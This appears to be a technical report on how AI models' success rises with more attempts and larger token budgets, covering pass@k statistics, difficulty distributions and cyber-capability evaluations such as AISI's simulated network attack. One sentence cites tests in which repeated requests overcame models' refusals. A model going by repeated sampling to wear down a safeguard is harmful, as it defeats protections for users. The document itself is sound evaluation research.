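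These fits warrant some caution. The theorem applies when k is large and most items have been solved, but the smallest model had solved only about a quarter of them after 10,000 attempts, so its exponent describes the middle of a curve rather than its tail. That many attempts is also too few to measure success rates much below 1 in 10,000. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that power laws are common partly because people design benchmarks to cover a range of difficulties, and partly because researchers are more likely to report neat patterns. Fifty cyber tasks that an evaluator picked for being hard might have a different distribution of difficulties.

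### When the power law fails

The share of tasks left unsolved falls faster than any power law if the suite has no hard tail, meaning no tasks with success rates close to zero. For example, two suites can both average a 1% success rate per attempt, with tasks' rates spread evenly from 0 to 2% in the first and from 0.5% to 1.5% in the second. After 1,000 attempts at each task, the model has yet to solve 5% of the first suite and only 0.07% of the second. After 10,000 attempts, 0.5% of the first suite remains unsolved and practically none of the second. In tests of how repeated requests overcome models' refusals, one model showed this faster improvement, which Schaeffer and colleagues attribute to the lack of any very resistant prompts.

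This also happens when the suite has no strict minimum success rate, if the density vanishes very rapidly as p approaches zero. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) shows this by adapting the proof.

On any finite suite, the curve eventually stops following a power law. A suite of 50 items has a hardest one that the model can still solve, and once k is well beyond 1/p for that item, the remaining failures decline exponentially. The power law holds only before that point, and with 50 items its tail may consist of three or four tasks. Replacing those tasks can completely change the far end of the curve.

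The other exception is an item that the model can't solve at all (p = 0). If 10 of the 50 items are like this, pass@k levels off at 80%, so the suite has no transition window. At any practical budget, an evaluator can't tell an item with p = 0 from one with p = 0.0001%, so a curve that seems to have levelled off may still be climbing very slowly.

### The beta-binomial model

To turn this into numbers for a particular suite, we need a specific difficulty distribution. The usual choice is the beta distribution with parameters α and β, whose density at success rate p is proportional to p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1). The beta-binomial model draws each item's success rate from this distribution and treats attempts at the item as independent given that rate. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) used a beta distribution in this way to describe coding and maths results, and Kazdan and colleagues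 fit α and β directly to the counts of successes.

The average single-attempt success rate is α / (α + β). Near zero, the density behaves like p^(α−1), so α corresponds to b in the theorem. A small α means that a large share of the items are hard.

The easiest way to calculate pass@k is to follow the items that haven't been solved yet. Among items that have failed j times, the chance of success on the next attempt is

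α / (α + β + j)

With α = 0.5 and β = 49.5, the first attempt succeeds with probability 0.5/50, or 1%. For items that have failed 50 times, the next attempt succeeds with probability 0.5/100, or 0.5%, and for items that have failed 950 times, the probability is 0.05%. The probability falls because the easier items have dropped out, even though no item has become harder.

Multiplying the chances of failure at each step gives the share of items still unsolved after k attempts. For these parameters, the product is very close to √(49.25 / (49.25 + k)). At k = 100 this is √0.33 = 0.57, so pass@100 is 43%.

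| Attempts per item | Every item at p = 1% | Beta(0.5, 49.5), average 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 8.8% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 78% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 93% |

At 10 attempts the two suites are hard to tell apart. At 1,000 attempts, an evaluator who assumed that all items had equal success rates would expect every item to be solved, but more than a fifth of the mixed suite is still unsolved. About a quarter of the items in the mixed suite have success rates below 0.1%, and these make up most of the unsolved items. The mixed suite reaches 10% solved at about 12 attempts and 90% at about 4,900, so its transition window, the ratio of those two budgets, is about 420, compared with 22 for the suite with equal items.

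Bay and Yearick prove that, for a given average success rate, a mixed suite always has a lower pass@k than a suite of equal items once k is 2 or more. Putting the average rate into the single-item formula therefore gives an upper bound on the mixed suite's pass@k. They also point out that the last unsolved items take many attempts to solve. Under a power law with exponent b, halving the number of unsolved items takes 2^(1/b) times as many attempts. That is 4 times as many for this beta distribution, and about 6.5 times for an exponent of 0.37, the value for the largest Pythia model.

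Findings differ on whether a beta distribution fits well enough. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the highest success rate in most of their data was around 1% or 10%, whereas a beta distribution extends to 100%. They added a third parameter to cap it and considered this critical for a good fit. Kazdan and colleagues, who include some of the same people, later found that the extra parameter didn't improve predictions. This isn't very surprising, because predictions at large k depend almost entirely on the distribution's shape near zero and hardly at all on its maximum.

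Coding results show the effect of mixed difficulty at higher success rates. Decugis and colleagues tested a 32-billion-parameter model on 454 competitive programming problems from LiveCodeBench. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 37.5% of them in one attempt, 54.0% in 10, 69.0% in 100 and 72.5% in 200. If every problem had had a success rate of 37.5%, ten attempts would have solved 99% of them. Their training problems showed why the climb is so slow, since most had success rates near 0 or near 1. On a suite like that, a model scores quite well on the first attempt and then gains little, because it has already solved the easy problems.

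The curve's shape also depends on the model's training. After reinforcement learning with GRPO, a common method, the same model solved 62.0% in one attempt, 76.7% in 10 and 83.7% in 100. Training raised success at every budget, but the gain from using 100 attempts instead of one shrank from 31.5 percentage points to 21.7.

Levi (2026), in *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail*, studies the effect of training on a linear predictor, a model simple enough to analyze mathematically, using examples of varying difficulty. As the amount of training data grows, the exponent of the power law rises until it reaches a ceiling set by how unpredictable the examples are. More training therefore steepens the approach to 100%, up to a point. Simulations and two small tests on real data showed the same pattern. The rise in exponent across the Pythia models is consistent with it, although those models differ in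 size rather than in training data. A linear predictor is very different from a cyber agent, so this result shouldn't be used to predict exponents, but it suggests that evaluators should measure the difficulty distribution again for each new model.

### Thresholds from parts that the model can retry separately

Nothing so far has produced a window narrower than 22. The clearest way to get a narrower one is a task where the model must solve all of many components and can retry each without losing the others. For example, an exploit might need a hundred separate values to be right, with a test that confirms each one.

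Suppose each try at a component succeeds with probability 1%, and the model gets k tries at each. It solves a given component with probability 1 − 0.99^k, and all 100 with probability

(1 − 0.99^k)^100

With 200 tries per component, the chance of success is less than one in a million. It is 10% with 376 tries and 90% with 682, so the transition window, the ratio of those two numbers of tries, is about 1.8. Doubling the tries from 341 to 682 raises the chance of success from under 4% to 90%, which would be impossible with fresh attempts at the whole task.

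The threshold is sharp because the task waits for its slowest component. After 200 tries the model has probably solved 87 of the 100 components, but success on the whole task needs the last one too, and the time at which the last of many similar components falls is fairly predictable. More components make it more so:

| Components, each at p = 1% | Tries per component for 10% | Tries per component for 90% | Transition window |
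|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 229 | 22 |
| 10 | 157 | 454 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 376 | 682 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 833 | 1,140 | 1.4 |

As the number of components grows, the window approaches 1, which makes this a sharp threshold in the strict mathematical sense that Perkins describes.

If the model works through the components in order and moves on as soon as it solves one, the relevant budget is the total number of tries. That total averages 10,000, and components that take fewer tries than average largely offset those that take more. The model has a 10% chance of finishing within about 8,700 tries and a 90% chance within about 11,300, so the window is only a factor of 1.3.

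Two conditions matter here. First, the model must be able to keep what it has solved. If it had to get all 100 components right in a single try, its chance would be 0.01^100, and no realistic budget would be enough. Second, the components must be about equally hard. If just one had a success rate of 0.1% instead of 1%, the window would widen from 1.8 to about 5.3, because the budget needed would depend mostly on that component.

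*DecompRL* (2026), a paper on training models to split programming problems into modules, interprets the power law for whole suites in a similar way. The curve would arise if every problem had several hidden sources of difficulty and the hardest one determined how many attempts the problem took. Under this interpretation, the difficulties range over several orders of magnitude, so the curve is broad rather than sharp. A long chain of steps is therefore not enough to predict a threshold. An evaluator would also want to know how often the model fails at each step, and whether one step accounts for most of the failures.

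### Thresholds from a pass mark

A pass/fail verdict can change abruptly while the underlying success rate rises smoothly. Suppose a test has 100 items, each with a 1% chance of being solved per attempt, and the pass mark is 50 items solved. After k attempts at each item, the number solved behaves like the number of heads in 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability pass@k. The chance of reaching 50 is 10% when pass@k is 43.2%, at about 56 attempts per item, and 90% when pass@k is 55.9%, at about 81 attempts. Increasing the attempts by a factor of about 1.45 therefore raises the chance of passing from 10% to 90%, while pass@k rises by less than 13 percentage points.

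Larger suites make the flip sharper, as with Perkins's coins. The factor is about 1.7 with 50 items and a pass mark of 25, and about 1.04 with 10,000 items and a pass mark of 5,000.

The chance of passing rises sharply only if the score moves through the pass mark quickly. It does when all the items are equally difficult, because their success rates are all near 50% at the same budget. Suppose instead that the items vary so much in difficulty that the score gains only 10 points with each tenfold increase in budget. If the evaluator draws a fresh set of 100 items from a large pool for each test, the expected score must rise by 12.7 points to take the chance of passing from 10% to 90%, which requires about 19 times the budget.

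But evaluators usually reuse the same items, which makes the flip quicker. In a very mixed suite, the model solves most items either almost always or almost never, so the total varies less from one test to the next than coin tosses would. An item that fails with probability u adds u(1 − u), or u − u², to the variance of the number solved. Doubling the attempts lowers the item's probability of failure from u to u², which is a gain of the same size. So for a fixed suite with independent items, the variance of the number solved equals the expected number of extra items solved by doubling the attempts.

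If the score rises 10 points per tenfold increase in budget, doubling the budget adds about 3 solved items out of 100. The score's standard deviation is then √3, or about 1.7 items. Going from a 10% to a 90% chance of passing takes a rise of about 2.6 standard deviations, or 4.4 items, which requires about 2.8 times the budget. A fixed suite's verdict can therefore change fairly abruptly even when its score rises slowly.

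The same shortcut works on the LiveCodeBench figures. Going from 100 attempts to 200 raised the 32-billion-parameter model's score from 69.0% to 72.5%, a gain of about 16 of the 454 problems. If someone repeated the 100-attempt test on the same problems, the number solved should therefore have a standard deviation of about √16 = 4. Assuming that every problem had the same 69% chance of being solved would give about 10.

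### Thresholds from a minimum length

Some tasks, like the film question that needs two searches, can't be finished in a short attempt. The success rate is zero until attempts are long enough to finish the task, and after that it depends on the model's ability.

The minimum can be quite precise if the task has many steps. Suppose a working solution takes 100 steps of about 100,000 tokens each, with a standard deviation of 50,000 tokens per step. The total averages 10 million tokens, and if the steps vary independently, its standard deviation is only ten times that of one step, or 500,000. A model that always succeeds eventually would have finished 10% of its runs by 9.4 million tokens and 90% by 10.6 million, so the window spans a factor of about 1.14. An evaluator who capped attempts at 8 million tokens would see almost no successes.

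But a minimum length takes the model from rarely succeeding to usually succeeding only if it usually succeeds once it has enough tokens. If the model solves the task in 1% of long attempts, raising the cap past 10 million tokens lifts the success rate per attempt from 0% to 1%. After that, the chance of at least one success grows slowly with the number of attempts, as usual, with a window of 22. A single long attempt would probably miss the change. To find it, the evaluator has to raise the cap and still make a few hundred attempts, which takes a lot of compute.

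A suite's average score can also rise smoothly even though success on each item jumps, if the items have different minimum lengths. Suppose the minimum lengths are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 million to 100 million tokens, and the model always succeeds above the minimum. The score then rises by 50 points for each tenfold increase in budget, passing 10% at 1.6 million tokens and 90% at 63 million, a 40-fold increase. The items jump together only if their minimum lengths are similar, or if they share an obstacle that the model overcomes at a certain budget. An evaluator looking for thresholds in token budgets should therefore plot the items separately as well as the average.

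### Thresholds from attempts that learn

The last way to get a threshold is to let each attempt use earlier ones, even if the model only remembers what has failed. Suppose the model has to find one password among 100 candidates. If each attempt picks one at random, p is 1% and 100 attempts succeed 63% of the time. If the model never repeats a guess, the chance of success after k attempts is exactly k%. Doubling from 50 attempts to 100 now adds 50 percentage points, twice the limit for fresh attempts. The window shrinks from a factor of 22 to a factor of 9, since success reaches 10% at 10 attempts and 90% at 90.

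Learning can do more than rule out wrong answers. Suppose it makes the model's success rate per attempt grow in proportion to the number of attempts, from 0.01% on the first to 0.1% on the tenth and 1% on the hundredth. The cumulative chance of success then passes 10% after 46 attempts and 90% after 214, so the window spans a factor of about 4.7, and doubling the number of attempts can add as much as 47 points. The window is narrower still if the success rate grows faster, for instance because one discovery unlocks the rest of the task. This rise is hard to predict from the early attempts. The first ten have a combined chance of success of about 0.5%, and an evaluator who assumed a constant success rate would extrapolate that to about 11% after 214 attempts instead of 90%.

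If a test stops work on each item once the model has solved it, an evaluator can use the test's records to check whether the model learns from earlier attempts. The evaluator calculates the share of still-unsolved items that the model solves on each successive attempt. With fresh attempts and fixed success rates, this share can only stay level or fall, as in the beta-binomial example, because the model tends to solve the easier items first. If the share rises with the number of attempts by more than chance would explain, the model is carrying something over from one attempt to the next, and the limits for fresh attempts no longer apply.

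## Measuring success as attempts and tokens increase

On whole test suites, measured success rises smoothly as evaluators allow more attempts or longer ones. Success on a single item may not rise smoothly, because some items are impossible to solve in attempts below a certain length. There is less evidence on single items, since most evaluators run each one only about five times.

### Building the two curves

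An evaluator can estimate pass@k for every k up to n from one set of n attempts per item. For example, suppose three items with ten attempts each produced 0, 1 and 4 successes. To estimate pass@3, the evaluator counts the batches of three attempts that contain only failures. Each item has C(10, 3) = 120 possible batches. With one success, C(9, 3) = 84 of them contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 84/120 = 30%. With four successes, C(6, 3) = 20 do, so the estimate is 83%. The item with no successes gets 0%, and the suite's pass@3 is the average of the three estimates, 38%.

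Pooling all 30 attempts first would give 42%, which is too high because the items aren't equally hard. The estimator doesn't depend on the order of the successes, so a smooth pass@k curve isn't evidence against the model learning between attempts.

To plot the cumulative success curve, an evaluator records how many tokens each run had used when it succeeded. The curve's height at t tokens is the share of runs that had succeeded by then, and a run that never succeeds counts as a failure throughout. Suppose an evaluator makes five runs at one item, each capped at 50 million tokens, and three succeed, after 3, 8 and 31 million. The curve stays at zero until 3 million tokens, where it rises to 20%, then rises to 40% at 8 million and 60% at 31 million. In a suite of 71 items with five runs each, one success raises the average by only 0.28 percentage points, so the suite's curve will look smooth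 even if success on each item comes suddenly.

### Success over repeated attempts

Much of the later work on repeated attempts builds on *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024). They measured pass@k, which they call coverage, on five sets of maths and programming problems, with up to 10,000 independent attempts per problem. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bugs from open-source projects, each attempt was a whole session with tools, and they stopped at 250 attempts per problem to save money.

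| Model and test | One attempt | Most attempts | Average gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, CodeContests | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000) | 1.8 points |
| Pythia 160M, MATH | 0.27% | 57% (10,000) | 14 points |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2, SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 56% (250) | 17 points |

Coverage rose smoothly in all five sets, and for the Llama and Gemma models it grew almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of attempts. A tenfold increase in fresh attempts could add at most 70 points, and none of the gains in the table comes near that. On CodeContests, however, each of the eight Pythia models failed all 10,000 of its attempts at every problem. These failures put the success rate on each problem below about 0.03%, but they can't show whether it is zero.

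Brown and colleagues also noticed that models from the same family seemed to have the same S-curve, shifted sideways. If that held exactly, an evaluator could measure the curve's shape on a cheap model and apply it to an expensive one. But the exponents that Schaeffer and colleagues later fitted to the Pythia data on MATH nearly double from the smallest model to the largest, so the larger models' curves differ in shape as well as position.

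The 2024 experiments mostly lacked long attempts. Outside SWE-bench Lite, the models answered in a single turn and couldn't run their code or react to errors. The newer studies of agents let models do both, and vary the length of attempts as well as their number.

### Producing a success and recognising it

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right, even if nobody could tell which one. This matters mainly when a program can't check every answer. For Llama 3 8B on MATH, Brown and colleagues found that the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. They also chose one answer per problem without the answer key, by majority vote or with a reward model (a second model trained to score answers). The largest improvement in accuracy over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

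Bay and Yearick explain why voting stops improving. As attempts accumulate, the vote settles on the model's most common answer, which may be wrong. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer 30% of the time, with the rest scattered over many other answers. With 1,000 attempts, the right answer will almost certainly appear, but the vote will almost certainly choose the wrong one, so accuracy falls from 20% with a single attempt to nearly zero.

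Evaluators should ask whether the actor they have in mind can check results. Someone attacking a copy of a program can see whether an exploit works, so pass@k describes their chances well. Someone who collects a thousand laboratory protocols but can't test them doesn't know which, if any, work, so pass@k overstates what they could do.

An imperfect checker can count wrong solutions as successes, a risk that grows with the budget and is worst for the rarest successes. If a test suite wrongly accepts one bad solution in 100, a model that never solves the problem still has a 92% chance of appearing to succeed at least once in 250 attempts. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same solution, though removing those problems changed their results little. They also read a sample of correct answers to grade-school maths problems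 to see if the model had merely guessed. The sample included 15 answers to problems with success rates of 10% or less. Three were for a problem with a wrong answer key, and 11 of the other 12 used valid reasoning, so the rare successes on these problems were mostly real.

### Success over longer runs

AISI and Irregular tested the effect of longer runs on parts of their private cyber suites, using models released in or before November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. AISI used a tool that compacts the earlier history so that runs could continue past the model's context window, the limit on how much text it can read at once. Irregular did something similar.

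The success rate rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of tokens. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points, so going from 25 to 50 million tokens gained about as much as going from 1 to 2 million, but took 25 times as many additional tokens. The newer models kept gaining at high budgets, while the older ones gained less.

A straight line of this kind implies a wide transition window. A score that gains s points with each tenfold increase in budget needs 80/s such increases to climb from 10% to 90%. Even at 40 points per tenfold increase, which is steeper than any curve in Brown's table, the budget would have to grow 100-fold to cover that range.

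About 8% of AISI's tasks, or about six in a suite of 71, were solved only between 10 and 50 million tokens. Some of these tasks may need more than 10 million tokens, but others may only appear to because there were so few runs per task. If a task's only success in five runs came at 20 million tokens, a sixth run might have solved it at 5 million. AISI warns that its samples are large enough to show that success rises with budget but too small to give precise success rates.

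### Gains on seven benchmarks

McFadyen and colleagues extended this work beyond cyber tasks. In their main experiment, six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 attempted tasks from five benchmarks. These cover command-line work (TerminalBench), repairs to real software (SWE-Bench Pro), advanced maths (FrontierMath), medical conversations (HealthBench), and expert questions from many fields (Humanity's Last Exam). Each model attempted each task ten times, five with feedback on whether its submissions were correct and five without. They added earlier AISI data on the 71 capture-the-flag tasks and The Last Ones, with five runs per task. This brought the total to 12 models, though no benchmark was run on all of them.

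To measure the gain from larger budgets, they compared the score at the largest budget typically used in published evaluations with the score at their own, higher cap. The last column below divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets.

| Benchmark | Budgets compared (tokens) | Average gain | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 points | 11.7 |
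| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 points | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 points | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 points | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 points | 0.1 |

Per tenfold increase in budget, scores on TerminalBench rose nearly as fast as those on FrontierMath. TerminalBench's raw gain was almost as small as SWE-Bench Pro's, but its budget grew by only a factor of 1.4. Gains also varied widely between models, with spreads of 11.0 points on FrontierMath and 10.4 on Humanity's Last Exam, almost as large as the average gains. The FrontierMath result is based on only 12 tasks.

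To decide whether a curve was still rising when the test ended, McFadyen and colleagues looked at the last doubling of the budget:

growth at the cap = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) / log₁₀(2)

The result is in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. If a model scores 40% at 25 million tokens and 43% at 50 million, its growth at the cap is 3/0.301, or about 10 points. The researchers call growth below 1 point weak.

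All ten models tested on the 71 cyber tasks were above that line at 50 million tokens. This is good evidence that the cap cut off some successes, but not that it cut off many. With 355 runs per model, just two runs that first succeed between 25 and 50 million tokens produce growth of 1.9 points. On FrontierMath, with 60 runs in each feedback condition, a single late success produces growth of 5.5 points. A cumulative curve can't fall, so luck can only push this measure up from zero. An evaluator who reports that a curve is still rising should also report the number of late successes.

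Newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, mainly because they solved more of the tasks at least twice in five runs and solved those tasks more reliably. They used fewer output tokens per solved task on only four of the six benchmarks in this analysis, so using fewer tokens explains less of the improvement.

### Why two accounts of software tasks differ

AISI reports in its blog post on this research that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%. This seems to contradict the gains of 1.3 and 0.3 points on the same two benchmarks.

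Most of the disagreement comes from where each comparison starts. Published evaluations of SWE-Bench Pro use from about 473,000 to 16 million tokens, once turn limits are converted to tokens. The paper starts at 16 million, so it leaves out the 1 to 10 million range that the blog post covers. On TerminalBench it starts at 7.3 million, near the top of the blog post's range. Raising the cap will therefore gain little for someone who already tests at the top of the usual range, but a lot for someone who tests at 1 million tokens.

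The blog post's figures are also probably relative increases. Success on FrontierMath rose by 11.7 percentage points to 62.5% at the benchmark's cap. That is a relative increase of 23%, close to the blog post's figure of about 22% for maths and academic tasks. If the figures are relative, the 25% increase for software is only about 13 percentage points.

### Where more tokens help little

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found little gain from larger token budgets on software tasks. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that the model completes with a given reliability, usually 50%. For METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), a researcher ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, with up to 8 million tokens per task. The cumulative curve hadn't levelled off at that cap, so he repeated the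 measurement with 32 million. In preliminary results, the time horizon barely changed.

Larger budgets made a much bigger difference on AISI's cyber tasks. AISI estimates that raising the budget from 2.5 to 50 million tokens lengthened the frontier time horizon, measured at 80% reliability, from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. The two findings don't directly conflict, because they involve different tasks, models, reliability levels and starting budgets. METR's result is consistent with the small gains on SWE-Bench Pro beyond 16 million tokens.

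One likely reason is that models stop producing new answers before they run out of tokens. McFadyen and colleagues stopped a run when a second model judged the last three submissions to be essentially the same. On SWE-Bench Pro with feedback, 31.0% of runs ended this way and only 0.3% used up their token budget. On TerminalBench, where scores were still rising, 13.2% of runs used up their budget.

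The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports that performance stopped improving beyond some number of tokens in every release period it covers. This finding and the cyber suite results, where all ten models' scores were still rising at the cap of 50 million tokens, can both be true, because the point where scores level off depends on the tasks and may lie beyond the cap.

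AISI plotted the fewest tokens any tested agent had needed to solve each of 78 cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, and found that this number rises with the time a skilled person would need. Each larger budget therefore reaches another group of longer tasks, which is one reason why suites with tasks of mixed length have smooth curves. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that this isn't a return on extra thinking, because bigger tasks take more work. On this view, a model that uses ten times the tokens on a job ten times the size hasn't improved its odds on any particular job. The distinction matters less for risk assessment, since a dangerous task that takes 30 million tokens is still within reach of anyone who can pay for them. It matters more for prediction, because the gain from the next budget increase depends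 on how many longer tasks the suite contains.

### Feedback and repeated submissions

Models in these experiments could submit many answers in one run, which raised scores on all five main benchmarks. The gain from the first submission to the best level reached ranged from 6.4 points on FrontierMath to 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam.

Telling the model whether each submission was right helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, where McFadyen and colleagues found that repeated submissions added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. On the other three benchmarks, feedback had no statistically significant effect on whether the model eventually succeeded. It may still have helped models succeed in fewer submissions on TerminalBench, where they reached 90% of the total gain within 5 submissions with feedback and 14 without.

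Even the runs without feedback measure only whether a model can produce a correct answer, not whether it can recognise one. A run counts as solved if any submission was correct, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. When the researchers counted only the first or the last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then abandoned it. Scores did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that reached a correct solution kept it.

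All the cyber runs used feedback, so there are no cyber runs without it to compare them with. Feedback is fairly realistic for cyber tasks, since an attacker can usually tell whether they have got in. It is much less realistic for expert questions, because a person who could mark every submission on Humanity's Last Exam would have little need for the model.

### One long run or ten short ones

An evaluator with 50 million tokens for a task can use them on one run or on ten runs of 5 million each. When successes are rare, ten short runs are nearly ten times as likely as one to produce a success. The 50-million-token run therefore does better only if its success rate is at least about ten times that of a short run. This will be true if the task takes at least 10 million tokens, because then all the short runs fail.

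McFadyen and colleagues made this comparison on their five main benchmarks, counting the ten short runs as a success if any of them succeeded.

| Benchmark | One run using the whole cap | Ten runs sharing it | Total budget at which ten runs pull ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5 to 10 million |
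| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23 to 30 million |

Restarts begin to help at low token budgets on questions that need no tools. On tasks where the model has to explore files or run programs, each run must first use tokens to get oriented, and the short runs only catch up near the cap. On SWE-Bench Pro, they catch up when each of the ten runs has 2.3 to 3 million tokens.

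Newer models gained less from restarts on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, the three newest (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. An evaluator who used last year's models to decide how to divide the token budget between the number of runs and their length may therefore be underestimating this year's models. The researchers didn't make this comparison for the cyber suite, so the best split for rare cyber successes is unmeasured.

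Restarts can again be more effective at larger budgets. In *When Agents Slow Down* (September 2026), Liu, Mang and colleagues gave four coding agents up to 100 million tokens per session on 14 open-ended problems, such as packing shapes tightly or speeding up a program. Solutions receive a score rather than a pass or fail, so the researchers could see whether a session was still improving. They compared the best solutions found at different budgets and converted the results into Elo ratings, the chess rating system in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning.

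Increasing the number of independent attempts tenfold adds 400 points on this scale. If one group has ten attempts and another has one, all from the same model, each of the 11 is equally likely to be the best. The larger group therefore wins with odds of ten to one, which corresponds to a 400-point advantage. This holds for any distribution of scores, provided there are no ties.

At small budgets, several agents improved faster than repeated fresh attempts would, so continuing a session helped more than starting again. By the largest budgets, every agent had fallen below that rate in the results pooled over all 14 problems. Liu and colleagues associate the slowdown with repeated compression of the agent's context, since agents improved no faster than fresh attempts would after the first few compressions. Strong human contestants on some of the same problems kept improving for days and overtook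 the agents.

On one packing problem, the researchers chose the session length based on the point where an agent falls below the 400-point rate. Splitting 100 million tokens into three sessions beat one long session by 264 Elo points and ten short ones by 355. Under the Elo formula, these gaps mean the three sessions would find the better solution about 82% of the time against the single session and 89% of the time against the ten. The result covers only one problem, but the method is easy to copy. An evaluator can run a few long sessions, find where progress drops below what a restart would give, and cap sessions there.

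### Progress on The Last Ones

The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, is a single task with 32 steps, so evaluators can measure partial progress. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the average number of completed steps rose with the token budget, and for Mythos Preview it was still rising at the limit of 100 million tokens. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* describes a later version of AISI's chart, in which the curves for older models such as GPT-4o flatten early, while those for the newest models climb steeply after 1 million tokens.

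The runs differed in ways the average doesn't show. Mythos Preview finished all 32 steps in 3 of its 10 runs and averaged 22 steps overall, so the other seven averaged only about 18. Those seven might all have stopped at the same obstacle, or some might have stopped early and others near the end. To find where a model stalls, an evaluator needs the step each run reached over time. Some averages also cover fewer runs at larger budgets. Claude Opus 4.5 and two other models had 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only five up to 100 million, so a bend in their curves at 10 million might come from the change in which runs are averaged.

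Complete success rises over a narrower range of budgets than the average number of steps does. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished the attack in 6 of 10 runs within 100 million tokens. No model finished with less than 30 million, so that checkpoint's success rate rose from zero to about 60% as the budget grew little more than threefold. This estimate is rough because it comes from only 10 runs, which give an exact 95% interval of 26% to 88%. Success never reached 90%, so we cannot report a transition window.

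Weaker models' success rates rise less on the same item. GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10 runs. NIST, the US standards agency, found that the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 finished in 1 of 10 and reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models. Kimi K3 can succeed with a budget above the minimum, but it rarely does.

It is unclear whether a cap of 100 million tokens is high enough to show where performance levels off. AISI expected Mythos Preview to improve further with a larger budget. But McFadyen and colleagues used the newer checkpoint and found that its average number of completed steps levelled off within the cap, close to the maximum. The oldest model in their data, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also levelled off, probably because it had reached the limit of its ability. The two plateaus look alike on their measure of growth at the cap, even though Mythos Preview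 was close to completing every step and Sonnet 4.5 was not.

When an attack has many steps, a small improvement on each step can also produce a large improvement in the completion rate. If every step had the same chance of ending the run, raising the pass rate per step from 96.3% to 98.4% would double the completion rate over 32 steps, from 30% to 60%. If extra tokens help the model recover from mistakes at each step, the completion rate can therefore climb quickly while the average number of steps completed rises more slowly.

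### Whether single items jump

Five runs per item are barely enough to detect a jump. Suppose all five runs on an item succeed after using between 10 and 50 million tokens. At 95% confidence, the true share of runs that finish in that range is at least 55%. If the model were making fresh attempts with a constant chance of success, a fivefold increase in attempts could add at most 53 percentage points. The five runs therefore narrowly rule out that explanation, but they would not if even one had failed or finished outside the range.

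Other evidence shows that at least some tasks have a minimum length. In *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, Huang, Hua and colleagues (November 2026) measured the fewest turns in which a model could complete command-line tasks. They told the model its turn limit, stopped it at that limit, and raised the limit in eight stages, from 1 turn to 80, until the model passed.

The researchers first checked the method on artificial tasks. When a task had ten independent steps, or a chain of ten steps that the model could read in advance, two current models passed every time within three turns by writing a script. The researchers then built a six-step chain in which the answer to each step was the key for decrypting the next one. No model passed this task within three turns, because a model can't script a step it can't yet read.

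Most existing benchmark tasks need very few turns. Of the solved tasks in four automatically generated collections, 94% passed within three turns, although models typically took five to seven without a limit. The number of turns a model uses is therefore a poor guide to the number it needs. This also casts some doubt on AISI's method of estimating how many tokens a task requires from the successful run that used the fewest, because a model under pressure to be brief might have needed fewer still. The doubt is only partial because a limit on turns doesn't limit tokens, and models that finished in a single turn wrote about twice as much output as they did without a limit.

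Newer models can also lower the minimum budget. AISI has six cyber tasks that would take an expert more than eight hours. With a cap of only 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and it solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap. The sixth task is the clearest case here of a larger budget leading to consistent success on a single task, although AISI doesn't give the success rate under the cap or the budget at which success became reliable.

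Huang and colleagues also built a suite whose items rise together. They wrote 105 tasks in which each stage depends on details of real software that the model discovers only by running it. One model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, solved 54 of them in at least one of two runs without a turn limit. These are the shares of the 54 that passed at each limit:

| Turn limit | Solved tasks that passed |
|---|---|
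| 10 | 4% |
| 20 | 19% |
| 40 | 61% |
| 80 | 93% |

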